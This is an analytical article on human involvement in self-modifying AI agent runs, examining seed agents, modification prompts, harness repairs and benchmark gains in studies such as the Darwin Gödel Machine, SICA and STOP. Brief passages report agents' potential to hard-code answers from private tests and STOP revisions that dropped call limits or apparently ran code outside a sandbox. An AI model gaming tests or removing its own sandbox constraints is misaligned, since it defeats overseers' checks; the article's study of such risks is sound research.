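# Human involvement in self-modifying agent runs: starting agents, instructions, repairs and selection

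## How a self-modifying agent run works and where people enter it

A self-modifying agent is a program, built around a large language model, that rewrites parts of its own software to get better at its tasks. It usually works in rounds. In each round the agent changes its code, prompts or tools, a set of tests scores the result, and later rounds build on it. In the best-known runs the scores rise over dozens of rounds, which researchers describe as self-improvement. People are involved from start to finish. They write the first version of the agent, tell it what sort of change to look for, decide which changes count, and sometimes step in during the run.

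### The part an agent can rewrite

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers set during training. To make a model fix a bug in a large program, somebody has to add a scaffold, which is software around the model: a prompt that states the job, tools for opening files and running commands, and a loop that feeds the results back to the model until the job is finished. A model plus a scaffold makes an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, also counts memory stores, skill libraries and stopping rules as parts of the scaffold, and uses "harness" as another word for it. Other researchers keep "harness" for the tests, acceptance rules, memory and descriptions around the loop, which decide what counts as an improvement. The two need separate names because people often let an agent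 edit its scaffold while controlling the harness themselves.

A scaffold is ordinary text, mostly program files and prompts in a folder, so an agent that can repair other people's code can also repair its own once somebody tells it where the folder is. The model's weights stay the same. Changing them would mean retraining the model, which costs far more than editing a few files.

Editing a few files can still greatly affect an agent's performance. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of programming problems with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. People designed those scaffolds, so the difference shows how much a better design can help, but not whether an agent could find one itself.

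### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The most cited study of self-modifying agents, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), takes its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the rewrite would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real software of this kind, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* uses a test instead. It changes the agent first, then measures whether the changed agent solves more programming problems.

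A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) begins with one human-written seed agent in an archive, which stores agents and their scores. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The program picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have the best odds, but weaker ones keep some chance too, so a poor variant can still found a successful lineage.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a failure. It receives the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the parent's attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. A human-written prompt asks it for one improvement to the agent's general coding ability. It phrases the answer like an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site.
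3. The parent receives that issue as a job and edits a copy of its own code. The edited copy is a new variant.
4. The program tests the variant on 10 tasks, to see whether it can still edit code at all, and then on 50 more if it can. On the more expensive of the two benchmarks, a variant that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive faces another 140.
5. A variant that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored below its parent. The program throws the others away. In the main run about half of the variants, 51.3%, could still edit code.

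Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, divide improvement cycles into diagnosing a limitation, proposing a revision, evaluating it and putting it into effect. The DGM's steps fit that pattern. The DGM's step 3 makes the loop recursive because, after the first round, the agent doing the editing may itself be the product of earlier edits. Changes that make the agent better at editing code might therefore also make it better at editing itself.

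Some parts of the loop are fixed, though. The DGM cannot change the rules for choosing parents and keeping variants, and a model outside the agent, o1, diagnoses the agent's failures. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to an agent diagnosing its own failures. They chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them at the time.

### What the scores measured

After 80 rounds, the DGM's best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, up from 20.0% for the seed agent. In a separate run on the Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

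SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the text of a GitHub issue and the project's code, and must change the code to fix the problem. Hidden tests check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI hired software developers to screen the problems and drop those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. Polyglot covers six languages (C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust), and most of its tasks require writing a solution from scratch in a single file. The developer of Aider, a popular hand-built coding agent, uses Polyglot to evaluate it. In the DGM's Polyglot run, the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet when editing themselves and o3-mini when taking the tests.

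Both headline figures come with small caveats. The SWE-bench score is based on at most 200 of the 500 tasks because testing is expensive. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, the rise looked larger on the subset of tasks used in the search, from 14.0% to 38.0%. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same two agents on the full benchmark, the seed agent's score barely changed and the best agent's fell by about seven points. That is roughly what one would expect when the best agent is chosen and scored on the same tasks.

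The gain from the SWE-bench run carried over to a newer model. The scaffold from that run could view files by line, replace particular strings, and make several attempts at a problem before choosing the best. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the seed scaffold with the same model. The Polyglot scaffold carried over less well. When tested with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 33.3%, against 32.0% for the seed scaffold.

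These numbers are also from 2025, and the benchmark has since become less useful. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI put the top score at 80.9% and announced that it had stopped reporting results. Its reviewers had found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 hard problems they audited, and leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Memorised answers distort a before-and-after comparison less when both agents use the same frozen model, but they could still matter if the later scaffold gives the model more chances to recall them.

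### Where people act

Zhang and colleagues credit the DGM with "fully autonomous self-improvement without human intervention" in a passage comparing the cost of a run with the cost of hiring engineers. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a plain-language account from one of the organisations behind the work, says the changes and tests take place under human supervision in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. The two statements are compatible because people can supervise a run without altering it. But people can influence a run in more than one way, and "without human intervention" rules out only some of them.

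| Where people act | When | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Seed agent and its tools | Before the run | What the first version can already do |
| Modification prompts | Before the run | Where the modifier looks and what kind of change it tries |
| Acceptance and selection rules | Before the run | Which variants survive and which become parents |
| Repairs and changed settings | During the run | Whether a broken test, tool or description stays broken |
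| Restarts | During a run or between runs | Which dead ends the final lineage leaves behind |
| Choice of run to report | After the run | Which curve the reader sees |

A choice made before the run stays the same throughout, so it cannot be what changed between round 10 and round 60. But it can make certain discoveries easier. The DGM's seed agent had a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files, and the agent's later discoveries included finer-grained editing. It is hard to tell how much of what the agent discovered had already been made likely by its designers. Anyone with the code and the budget can investigate this by changing the seed agent or the prompt, running the loop again and comparing the results.

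An intervention during the run raises a more awkward problem, because the person making it has already seen some of the results. Their judgement of those results then shapes the rest of the run, although the agent was supposed to do that learning itself. If performance improves soon after the intervention, the performance curve alone cannot show whether the person or the agent caused the improvement. A second run from the same seed agent will not include the intervention unless someone repeats it, so an outsider needs a log of interventions as well as the published code to reproduce the result.

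*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for food delivery. The system retrains the model's weights on the model's own mistakes, while the people responsible for the surrounding software repair it. Over five updates, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. But engineers were also changing the surrounding software during that time, so Jiang and colleagues say they cannot attribute the decline to the model alone. In each period they also ran the new model alongside the commercial one it was meant to replace, in the same software, so the comparison between the two models is still valid despite the software changes.

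Restarting runs and choosing which one to report can improve the published results without improving any agent. A team that runs a noisy loop five times and publishes the best curve reports that run accurately but misleads readers about the method. Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot experiment three times and reported a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain that result. The headline SWE-bench result comes from a single run.

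### Closed rounds, open runs

Chen and colleagues sort systems into three categories by who validates an improvement, and Jiang and colleagues use this scheme to classify CARE. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each change. In a human-on-the-loop system, changes are checked using an automatic signal such as a test result, while people audit the outcomes and decide what goes into use. A closed-loop system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. Chen and colleagues find that nearly all the work they survey is human-on-the-loop.

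Jiang and colleagues report that CARE also uses outside help. A person approves every release, and a more powerful external model inspects the conversations, diagnoses what went wrong and writes the corrections.

Chen and colleagues define a closed loop by the absence of human *review*, but Jiang and colleagues' paraphrase of the scheme defines it by the absence of human *intervention*. The difference matters when a person mends a faulty test between two rounds, because that person has intervened without reviewing any change. A DGM round is closed by the first definition, since no one inspects a variant before it enters the archive. The second definition is stricter and requires that nobody intervened at any point in the run.

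In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) had coding agents improve the software of a simulated kitchen robot over 123 rounds. The goal was for the robot to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. In each round, the robot tried its tasks, an automatic evaluator judged each step, an agent wrote a fix, and trials in simulation determined whether the fix went live. A standing rule forbade people to write any of the robot's skills.

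Within a single round, this loop is about as closed as such loops get. The case is useful because Wang also counted the repairs people made to the harness over the whole run. There were 113, nearly one per round on average and about two for every accepted change by the agents. People also switched the agents' model or its reasoning effort twice, introduced two easier tasks partway through, and added new tests late in the project. The agents never succeeded at the fridge task, so there was no success there that the repairs could have produced.

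The label "closed-loop" can therefore fit every round of a run without fitting the run as a whole. The scheme was not designed to capture this difference. Chen and colleagues point out that it records what a system improves and who validates the result, but not how a single system develops over time. A claim that a loop was closed therefore has to specify the period it covers.

### Which part earned the rise

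A rising score reflects the combined effect of the frozen model, the scaffold that people wrote first, the prompt that guided the changes, the rules for selecting them, any repairs people made along the way, and the agent's own edits. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes claims about a product, such as a better final agent, from claims about the process that made it. A higher final score can support only claims about the product. Evidence about the process is scarcer. Of 90 studies whose authors described their own systems as recursively self-improving, only 22% evaluated the results of two or more reruns of the full loop. The DGM's 50.0% can be accurate for its best agent without showing how much of the 30-point rise came from the agent's changes to itself and how much came from the people who built the loop and chose its rules.

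## The hand-written starting agent and its tools

The gain from a self-modifying run is measured against the score of a starting agent that people wrote, so their choices can affect the size of the gain before the run begins, often unintentionally. If the starting agent lacks something that any engineer would add, the run can easily raise the score by adding it. Later variants also inherit any good tools and routines the starting agent has, so part of the final agent's quality can come from human work. Published runs show both effects, sometimes in the same system.

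### The DGM's two tools

The DGM's seed agent is a language model with two tools and a short prompt. The prompt gives the code's location, the problem to solve and how to run the project's tests. The model then chooses its own steps.

One tool runs commands in bash, a standard command line on Linux. The other is an editor with three commands. "View" shows a whole file with line numbers, or lists the contents of a folder. "Create" makes a new file. "Edit" replaces everything in a file with new text. The model receives a written description of each tool, and the editor's description ends: "No partial/line-range edits or partial viewing are supported."

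To change one line of a 2,000-line file with this editor, the model has to read the whole file and write out all 2,000 lines again. This takes time and money, and the model could introduce a mistake in any line it rewrites.

The finer-grained editing that the DGM's agents later added fills exactly the gap that the editor's description points out, and that description was part of the code that they were editing. (Zhang and colleagues put viewing by line and replacing strings first among their examples of discoveries, but do not say that these came first in the run.)

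The seed agent could already do from the command line much of what the improved editor later did. The description of its bash tool recommends the command sed for printing lines 10 to 25 of a file, and sed can also change single lines. The new editor was therefore a smaller discovery than it first appears, but it made an existing ability easier to use, which can help a language model a great deal.

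The starting agent also did not specify how finer-grained editing should work. Zhang and colleagues found that different versions of it performed very differently, so the loop still had to find one that worked. The tool descriptions gave no similar hint of other discoveries, such as making several attempts and choosing the best. Engineers already used these techniques by hand, but nobody had built them into this starting agent.

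Zhang and colleagues say they kept the seed agent "intentionally lightweight" so that self-improvement would show up clearly. That is sensible for testing whether the loop can improve an agent at all, but it makes the size of the improvement harder to interpret, because a bare seed offers many easy gains. In a comparison run where the unimproved seed agent made every edit, scores also rose quickly at first before levelling off.

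### A larger starting agent with the same weak editor

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, put much more into their starting agent. Their system, SICA, also edits its own code over repeated rounds, and the best-performing version so far makes the next change. They wanted a practically useful agent, so they "started with a sophisticated coding agent".

SICA's main agent delegates most of its work to sub-agents, which are separate calls to a model with their own instructions. One handles coding, one general problem-solving and one difficult reasoning. Each sub-agent returns only a summary of its work, which keeps the main agent's input short during long jobs. A supervising model, the overseer, checks progress every 30 seconds by default and can message or cancel an agent that keeps repeating the same steps. Another tool analyses the archive of earlier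 versions, so that an agent looking for its next improvement can compare them and see which problems they failed.

The prompts also contain human know-how. The coding sub-agent's prompt sets out a working routine: read the documentation, learn the project's conventions, make the smallest effective change, test the program from end to end, and tidy up. The overseer's prompt covers a mistake specific to self-modification. An agent that has just edited one of its tools may try to test the tool by calling it, but the running copy does not contain the edit. The overseer is instructed to step in immediately and have the agent launch the new version or write a test script instead. This instruction seems to come from earlier failed attempts, and it would help every variant that kept the overseer.

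SICA could rewrite all of this, but none of the 14 changes that Robeyns and colleagues list replaces the overseer or the three sub-agents. The agent's organisation seems to have stayed largely as people designed it, while its tools changed.

SICA's starting agent could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file, much like the DGM's. The SICA paper's text calls the agent sophisticated, while a diagram caption describes the starting point as the minimal code needed for self-improvement. Each description is fair for different parts of the agent.

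SICA's starting agent had sub-agents and supervision, but it did not visibly outperform the DGM's much simpler starting agent on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 17% of its sample of tasks, against 20.0% for the DGM's, and both relied mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The samples and time limits differed, so the three-point gap means little. Still, one would expect SICA's agent to have a clear advantage if these tasks required sub-agents and supervision.

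### SICA's rise from 17% to 53%

Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA for 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000 in model use. They tested each version on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 50 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and two sets of their own, which covered editing files and finding where a program defines a given name. The table shows each change and the score that followed it. The times are averages over all four sets.

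| Iteration | Change | SWE-bench Verified | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | Starting agent | 17% | 130 s |
| 1 | Editor that chooses among editing strategies | 14% | 124 s |
| 2 | Quicker overwriting tool | 17% | 151 s |
| 3 | Editing by differences between versions | 22% | 127 s |
| 4 | Simpler tests for the edit checker | 38% | 148 s |
| 5 | Tool that summarises relevant code | 30% | 135 s |
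| 6 | Clean-up of input to the editor | 37% | 134 s |
| 7 | Tracking of file states during edits | 33% | 135 s |
| 8 | Shorter output after edits | 27% | 129 s |
| 9 | Finder for names defined in the code | 47% | 126 s |
| 10 | Better routing of file-editing tasks | 46% | 107 s |
| 11 | Size limit for handling large files | 44% | 130 s |
| 12 | Name finder that combines two search methods | 44% | 104 s |
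| 13 | Edit output that adapts to context | 27% | 113 s |
| 14 | Faster analysis in the name finder | 53% | 117 s |
| 15 | Not in the published list | 51% | 115 s |

Ten of the 14 listed changes concern editing files or checking edits, and the other four concern finding or summarising code. The agent was mostly working on editing, the weakness its designers had left in it, and two of the four test sets measured those skills.

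Crediting each rise or fall in score to the modification listed beside it is risky. SWE-bench performance jumped from 22% to 38% at iteration 4, when the listed modification simplified some tests to make the code easier to maintain. It later dropped from 44% to 27%, then reached its peak of 53% in the next iteration. With 50 tasks, chance alone gives each score a standard error of roughly five to seven points. A single pass-or-fail attempt at each of 50 tasks can also produce only even percentages, so scores such as 17% and 53% must involve something else, perhaps repeated attempts or partial credit. The overall rise of 36 points is too large to be this kind of noise, but many of the individual steps are small enough to be.

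SICA's five-minute limit on each problem explains some of the rise. An agent that writes out an entire file to change a few lines may run out of time on a problem it would otherwise solve. A faster editor then raises the score even if the agent is no better at working out what to fix. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the short time limit, and to a lesser degree the cost limit, may have made the first scores lower than one would expect from the model. They add that "much of the initial improvement" came from features that made file editing faster and the agent cheaper, and that ordinary SWE-bench scores would not reward these features as much.

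The average times do not show how large this effect was, because they combine SWE-bench with three other sets of tasks. Rerunning the first and best agents with a much longer time limit would give a fairer estimate. If the gap between their scores shrank, the reduction would be the part of the gap that came from finishing within the original limit.

### When the starting agent leaves little to fix

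Robeyns and colleagues also tested SICA on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This time the agent barely improved. The starting agent already averaged 76% over the two sets, and its reasoning sub-agent used OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA by itself at its high reasoning setting.

There was little to gain because people had already supplied the most useful component, the reasoning sub-agent. In many cases in the logs, the main agent just passed the question to this sub-agent and returned its answer. Some of SICA's additions were meant to make the agent reason more systematically, but Robeyns and colleagues suspect that they interrupted o3-mini's own reasoning and made it worse.

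The result depends on the kind of task as well as on the seed. Answering a self-contained science question requires little file handling or searching, so better tools help less. Still, the result shows that a self-editing loop can stall well short of a perfect score. How much the loop can improve depends on how many of the remaining failures a change to the scaffold could fix, and that number depends on the model, the tasks and what the seed already contains.

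### The DGM's agents with other models

The DGM is an unusually clear example of headroom because Zhang and colleagues tested the seed agent and the best evolved agents with several models. Each benchmark's best agent came from a separate run.

| Benchmark | Model | Seed agent | Best evolved agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Polyglot, full set | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot, full set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
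| Polyglot, full set | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, subset | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, subset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, subset | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |

On Polyglot, the evolved scaffold more than doubled the seed's score with o3-mini, the model used for testing during the run. With either Claude model, it solved about three more of the 225 tasks than the seed did. The unmodified seed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than the evolved agent with o3-mini, so changing the model raised the score slightly more than 80 rounds of scaffold changes did.

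In the Polyglot results, the evolved scaffold did no harm with the Claude models, but nearly all of its benefit was specific to o3-mini. This supports only a weak version of Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the improvements generalise across models. Perhaps the run repaired difficulties that o3-mini had with the seed's tools and that the Claude models never had. The scores fit that explanation but cannot confirm it. They do rule out the scaffold adding a fixed amount of skill to every model.

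The SWE-bench results are much better evidence of an improvement that carries over to other models. The evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 40.5 points even though the loop never used that model, so the gain is unlikely to come from tuning to one model's quirks.

In the same rows, the seed scored higher on Polyglot with each stronger model, but on SWE-bench it solved 20.0% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19.0% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The better model brought no benefit there, which suggests that the seed scaffold was holding it back. The 40.5 points therefore reflect both the quality of the evolved scaffold and how much the seed limited the model. Testing the same model on the same tasks in a competent human-written scaffold would help to separate the two.

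Zhang and colleagues also tested each evolved agent on the other benchmark. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had not encountered during its run, almost as high as the 30.7% of the agent that evolved there. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a modest improvement on the starting agent's 20.0%. The SWE-bench agent's result counts in the DGM's favor, because it shows that the agent had learned something useful beyond SWE-bench. It also suggests that much of the gain on both benchmarks came from fixing the same general weaknesses in a very plain starting agent.

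### An earlier seed, chosen for what it would produce

Before the DGM and SICA, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) had already started from a simple seed, a short program called a seed improver. The improver took a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompted a language model for better versions, and returned the one with the highest score. STOP then gave the improver its own code to improve. STOP predates agents that can work through large software projects, and its tasks were small algorithmic puzzles, but like the DGM and SICA it put a frozen model inside a program that rewrites itself.

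With GPT-4, the improver got better over several rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one improved version on five new kinds of puzzle. It scored higher than the seed on all five, but the gains varied widely. On 3-SAT, which requires finding values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. On a version of the quadratic assignment problem, which requires placing facilities in good locations, it rose from 20.6% to 22.1%.

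Zelikman and colleagues say the simple seed kept the prompts short and cheap, avoided confusing layers of code inside prompts, and left GPT-4 free to be creative. They also say they tried other versions of the seed prompt and kept the one that led GPT-4 to the most novel proposals, so they chose the seed partly based on its results. A curve that begins at round zero can't show this influence, because the choice was made earlier.

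In experiments by Zelikman and colleagues, an improver from the tenth round still contained the seed's instruction to "Be as creative as you can under the constraints". But when they wrote limits on the number of model calls into the seed, later versions often dropped them in the name of simplification. In another test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 separate revisions of a seed containing a setting that confined code to a sandbox. A simple text check flagged 0.42% of the revisions for apparently running code outside the sandbox. Human design choices therefore tend to persist in later versions, but a modifier can remove any part it can edit, including parts its designers wanted to keep.

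A good seed was not enough by itself. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, the same improver started at a higher score, 65% against 61%, but got worse on average over the rounds. Only 12% of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5 produced reasonable ideas but often implemented them badly. A simple seed may leave room for easy gains, but the model modifying it still has to be competent enough to achieve them.

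### Two methods, one starting agent

More recent studies often compare two ways of running the loop from the same seed agent. If both methods also use the same model and tasks, a weak seed cannot by itself explain why one performs better.

Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, built on HyperAgents, a 2026 extension of the DGM in which the modifier, the part that writes modifications, can itself be modified. They added a program that forecasts how a proposed change will affect each task. If the forecast is poor, the modifier can revise the change once before the tests begin.

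Both methods started from an agent that solved 27 of 166 held-out Polyglot tasks (16.27%). Xie and colleagues used a separate set of 60 tasks to make and select changes. Across five runs of each method, the median gain on the held-out tasks was 13.25 percentage points (22 tasks) with forecasts and 5.42 points (nine tasks) without. Gains on held-out tasks are better evidence of improvement than gains on the tasks used for selection.

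Full coding runs with forecasts used about 170 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) on average, against 49 million for ordinary HyperAgents, so the held-out comparison does not hold token use equal. With equal token budgets, the forecasting method still did 10.9% better on a measure that rewards finding strong agents early, but that measure uses the 60 tasks from the run. The forecasting method also had an extra component written by people, although the starting agents were the same.

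Like Zhang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues kept their initial programs simple, in their case to leave room for strategies to develop. Because the methods shared a starting point, the 7.83-point difference between them is easier to trust. The shared start does much less to support the 13.25-point gain, which still includes any improvements that were easy because the starting agent was simple.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their method (MGM) with the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), an earlier method related to the DGM. In MGM, a modifier can compare several attempts, including attempts by agents from other lineages, before it makes a change. Both methods used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a budget of 200 task evaluations. On a subset of SWE-bench Verified, both started at 68.3%, and HGM reached 73.3% and MGM 78.3%. On Polyglot, both started at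 50.8%, and HGM reached 77.9% and MGM 93.2%.

Liu and colleagues tested the agents that had evolved on Polyglot on benchmarks that neither run had used. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, the seed scored 16.7%, MGM's agent 26.7% and HGM's agent 13.3%, below the seed. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages, the seed scored 41.7%, HGM's agent 43.3% and MGM's 55.0%. So a gain of 27 points on Polyglot did not guarantee a gain on other benchmarks. These tests used subsets, and the team says it could afford few independent runs, so the exact ranking could change with more runs.

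They also tried other models, and the result was much like the DGM's on SWE-bench. The seed scaffold scored 68.3% with Qwen, the model MGM's scaffold had evolved with, but only 45.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. MGM's scaffold raised the Qwen score by 10 points to 78.3% and the DeepSeek score by 30 points to 75.0%. The final scores were close, so most of the difference in gain came from how poorly the seed suited DeepSeek.

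A table of final scores can mislead even when every entry is correct, because it leaves out where each agent started. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives before-and-after scores for SICA and the DGM in its review of related work, but only the final 78.3% for MGM. MGM gained 10 points over its starting agent and the DGM gained 30, yet a reader comparing MGM's 78.3% with the DGM's 50.0% might conclude that MGM's loop achieved more. Neither the final scores nor the gains compare the loops fairly, since the models and starting scores were so different.

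### When "every search needs a start" is a good answer

A researcher could reasonably reply that people choose the starting point of any optimisation, and few would say that this makes the result theirs. A simple starting agent is also cheap to run and easy for others to copy, and it reduces the suspicion that the designers hid a finished solution inside it.

A weak seed does not invalidate every claim about a run. A fair comparison between the seed and the final agent, with the same model and limits and on tasks that did not guide the search, is enough to show whether the loop improved this particular agent. Giving two methods the same seed and an equal budget is enough to show whether one beats the other, at least for seeds of that kind.

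A basic starting agent is also enough when the final agent is compared with good human designs, because the starting agent's score doesn't enter that comparison. Zhang and colleagues' best SWE-bench agent performed about as well as the leading open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, though not as well as the best closed systems. Their best Polyglot agent clearly beat Aider, although their starting agent had scored below it. These comparisons are a better guide to the quality of the evolved agents than their improvement over a starting agent whose editor could not change individual lines. The SWE-bench comparison also suggests that much of the 30-point gain repeated progress human engineers had already made.

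The size of the gain does not measure the power of the self-modification loop. A 30-point gain from a bare starting agent does not imply that the loop would add 30 points, or even five, to a well-equipped one. If the starting agent's own documentation mentions a missing feature, adding that feature does not show that the agent invented it. Robeyns and colleagues also found that SICA's first ideas often shaped its later ones, which tended to be variations on the same theme. A conspicuous flaw in the starting agent could therefore influence a run well after the agent had fixed it.

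Researchers could test the seed's effect directly by running the same loop from two seeds, one bare and one to which a competent engineer has added the obvious tools. If both runs finish at about the same level, the seed mostly affected how large the improvement looked. If the better seed finishes well ahead, human design still contributes to the final agent's performance. If the better seed hardly improves, the bare seed's gain came mostly from making up for the missing tools. Zelikman and colleagues named the study of alternative seeds as future work in 2023.

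Xie and colleagues have since run a partial version of this test. In experiments on grading mathematical proofs, they kept the initial task-solving and modifying agents the same and changed only the forecasting program. Some runs began with a basic version written by people, and others with a version that had already evolved on different tasks. Median held-out accuracy was four points higher with the evolved version. Earlier self-modification had largely produced this better start, but people had still picked it from among the evolved versions, partly because it contained fewer rules specific to its old tasks.

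## Human-written instructions for what to change

A modifier that can rewrite every file in its scaffold still needs a basis for choosing what to change. In most systems, people provide this in a modification prompt, which they write before the run and the program reuses in every round. They decide what evidence the prompt includes, and a weakness that doesn't show up in that evidence is hard for the modifier to find. They can also name the kinds of changes they want and warn about mistakes they have seen before. The model still works out the edits itself, but an instruction repeated in all 80 rounds of a run can affect what kinds of edits accumulate.

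### The Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis prompt

In the DGM, the human-written text goes to the diagnosing model, o1, and o1's reply becomes the coding agent's job. Zhang and colleagues print the full prompt from their SWE-bench run. It begins with a short guide to the agent's code, covering the main file, the folders that hold prompts and tools, and the layout required for every tool. It then gives several pieces of advice, the parent's complete code, the material from one failed task and a form for the answer. The table lists the instructions in order, and the effects in its right-hand column are inferences from the wording.

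| Instruction to o1 | Likely effect on the search |
|---|---|
| The agent is good at picking tools, so do not build a workflow that forces it to use one | Fewer rigid sequences of steps |
| Common tools need little explanation, but unusual ones may need instructions in the agent's prompt | New tools arrive with text on how to use them |
| Make tools general, with no file paths or other details from one project | Fewer fixes that help with only one project |
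| Do not write "while True" loops, which repeat until something stops them and can leave the agent stuck | Fewer variants that never finish |
| Check how helper functions work before using them, and list new packages in the requirements file | Fewer variants that crash |
| Propose one detailed plan that is not specific to any issue or project | One main idea to test per variant |
| The agent cannot see the private tests and should write its own | More attention to testing |
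| Ignore dependencies and set-up, which are already in order | No effort spent on problems outside the agent |
| Where possible, change an existing tool instead of adding a new one | More work on the command line and the editor |

Asking for one plan makes the results easier to interpret, because the score of a variant with five unrelated changes would not show which of them had helped. However, two changes that only help together have to be made one after the other, and the first may look useless until the second is made. The DGM can handle this because its archive keeps variants that score below their parents.

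The preference for changing existing tools probably mattered too, because the seed agent had only two. Elsewhere in the prompt, Zhang and colleagues give better or new tools as their example of a general improvement. The seed editor's description also named its missing feature, so o1 was quite likely to propose finer-grained editing eventually. The prompt doesn't mention making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose the best one, so the instructions contributed less to that idea, though the models' training may have contributed something.

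The answer format also prescribes reasoning steps. The model o1 has to summarise what the agent did, list possible improvements, choose one, suggest how to build it, and write the result up as a GitHub issue. The program passes only the last two parts to the coding agent. So o1, guided by the human-written text, decides what to change, and the coding agent decides how to make the change. A variant that becomes a better programmer can carry out o1's plans better, but it cannot improve how o1 makes them.

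### The private tests

The material on the failed task includes SWE-bench's private tests and their results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could use these to raise its score by hard-coding the answers. They inspected the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised particular tests. They also point out that the improvements often carried over to other tasks and models, which hard-coded answers would not do.

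The agent from the SWE-bench run scored about twice as high as the seed on Polyglot, a benchmark it had never seen, which is a good defence against the charge of cheating. The coding agent also received only the suggestion and issue that o1 wrote, so it could learn details of a test only if o1 included them.

The tests also show o1 what the agent should have done, which the log does not. This help is legitimate, but the defence does not cover it. Suppose an agent fixes a date-handling bug for one calendar format and the private test checks two. With the test, o1 can immediately see that the agent stopped too early. Without it, o1 would have to work out from the log and the issue that a second format mattered. People wrote those tests, so each diagnosis draws on their knowledge of the right answer. An agent trying to improve on new work, where nobody has yet written such tests, would not have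 that help.

Readers can't tell from the published scores how much this help contributed, because the paper's comparison runs vary the archive, the choice of parents and the modifier, but not the evidence that o1 receives.

One of those runs gives a rough idea of how far good instructions can take an agent that never gets better at editing itself. The seed agent made every edit, while o1 diagnosed failures as before. The best score on SWE-bench still rose from 20.0% to 39.0%, compared with 50.0% for the full DGM. On the Polyglot tasks used in the search, it rose from 14.0% to 28.0%, compared with 38.0%. More than half of the full DGM's gain on each benchmark was therefore possible without improving the agent that made the edits. The diagnosis prompt, o1's reasoning, the seed agent's programming ability and the selection of good variants all contributed to that part of the gain, but these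 runs don't show how much each contributed.

### A correction in the Polyglot prompt

For the Polyglot run, Zhang and colleagues added a passage about tool schemas, which are structured descriptions of the inputs a tool accepts. They reminded o1 to put certain labels at the right level of the schema, give every input a type and a description, and use only settings it had already seen. For example, they disallowed the settings "minItems" and "maxItems" in "edit_line_ranges".

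The seed agent had nothing called "edit_line_ranges". The name looks like an input to an improved editor that accepts a list of line ranges to change.

This suggests that people revised the prompt after seeing variants fail. Somebody probably saw an agent's new line-range editing tool break because its schema contained unsupported settings, and wrote a warning for later agents. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't explain where the passage came from. The example could be invented, but it is an unusually specific mistake to think of in advance. The code repository that Zhang and colleagues released has only five commits (saved sets of changes), probably too few to show how the prompts developed.

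If the inference is right, the published Polyglot run started with a lesson that people had drawn from an earlier failure, so the agents did not have to discover that mistake or lose variants to it. The warning about "while True" loops may have a similar origin, although an experienced programmer might well have included it from the start.

Whatever its origin, the example also shows any model given the prompt that an agent of this kind might edit files by line range, so finer-grained editing in the Polyglot run is poor evidence of independent discovery. The same feature is better evidence in the SWE-bench run, where the prompt contains no such example, although the seed's tool description had already mentioned that the feature was missing.

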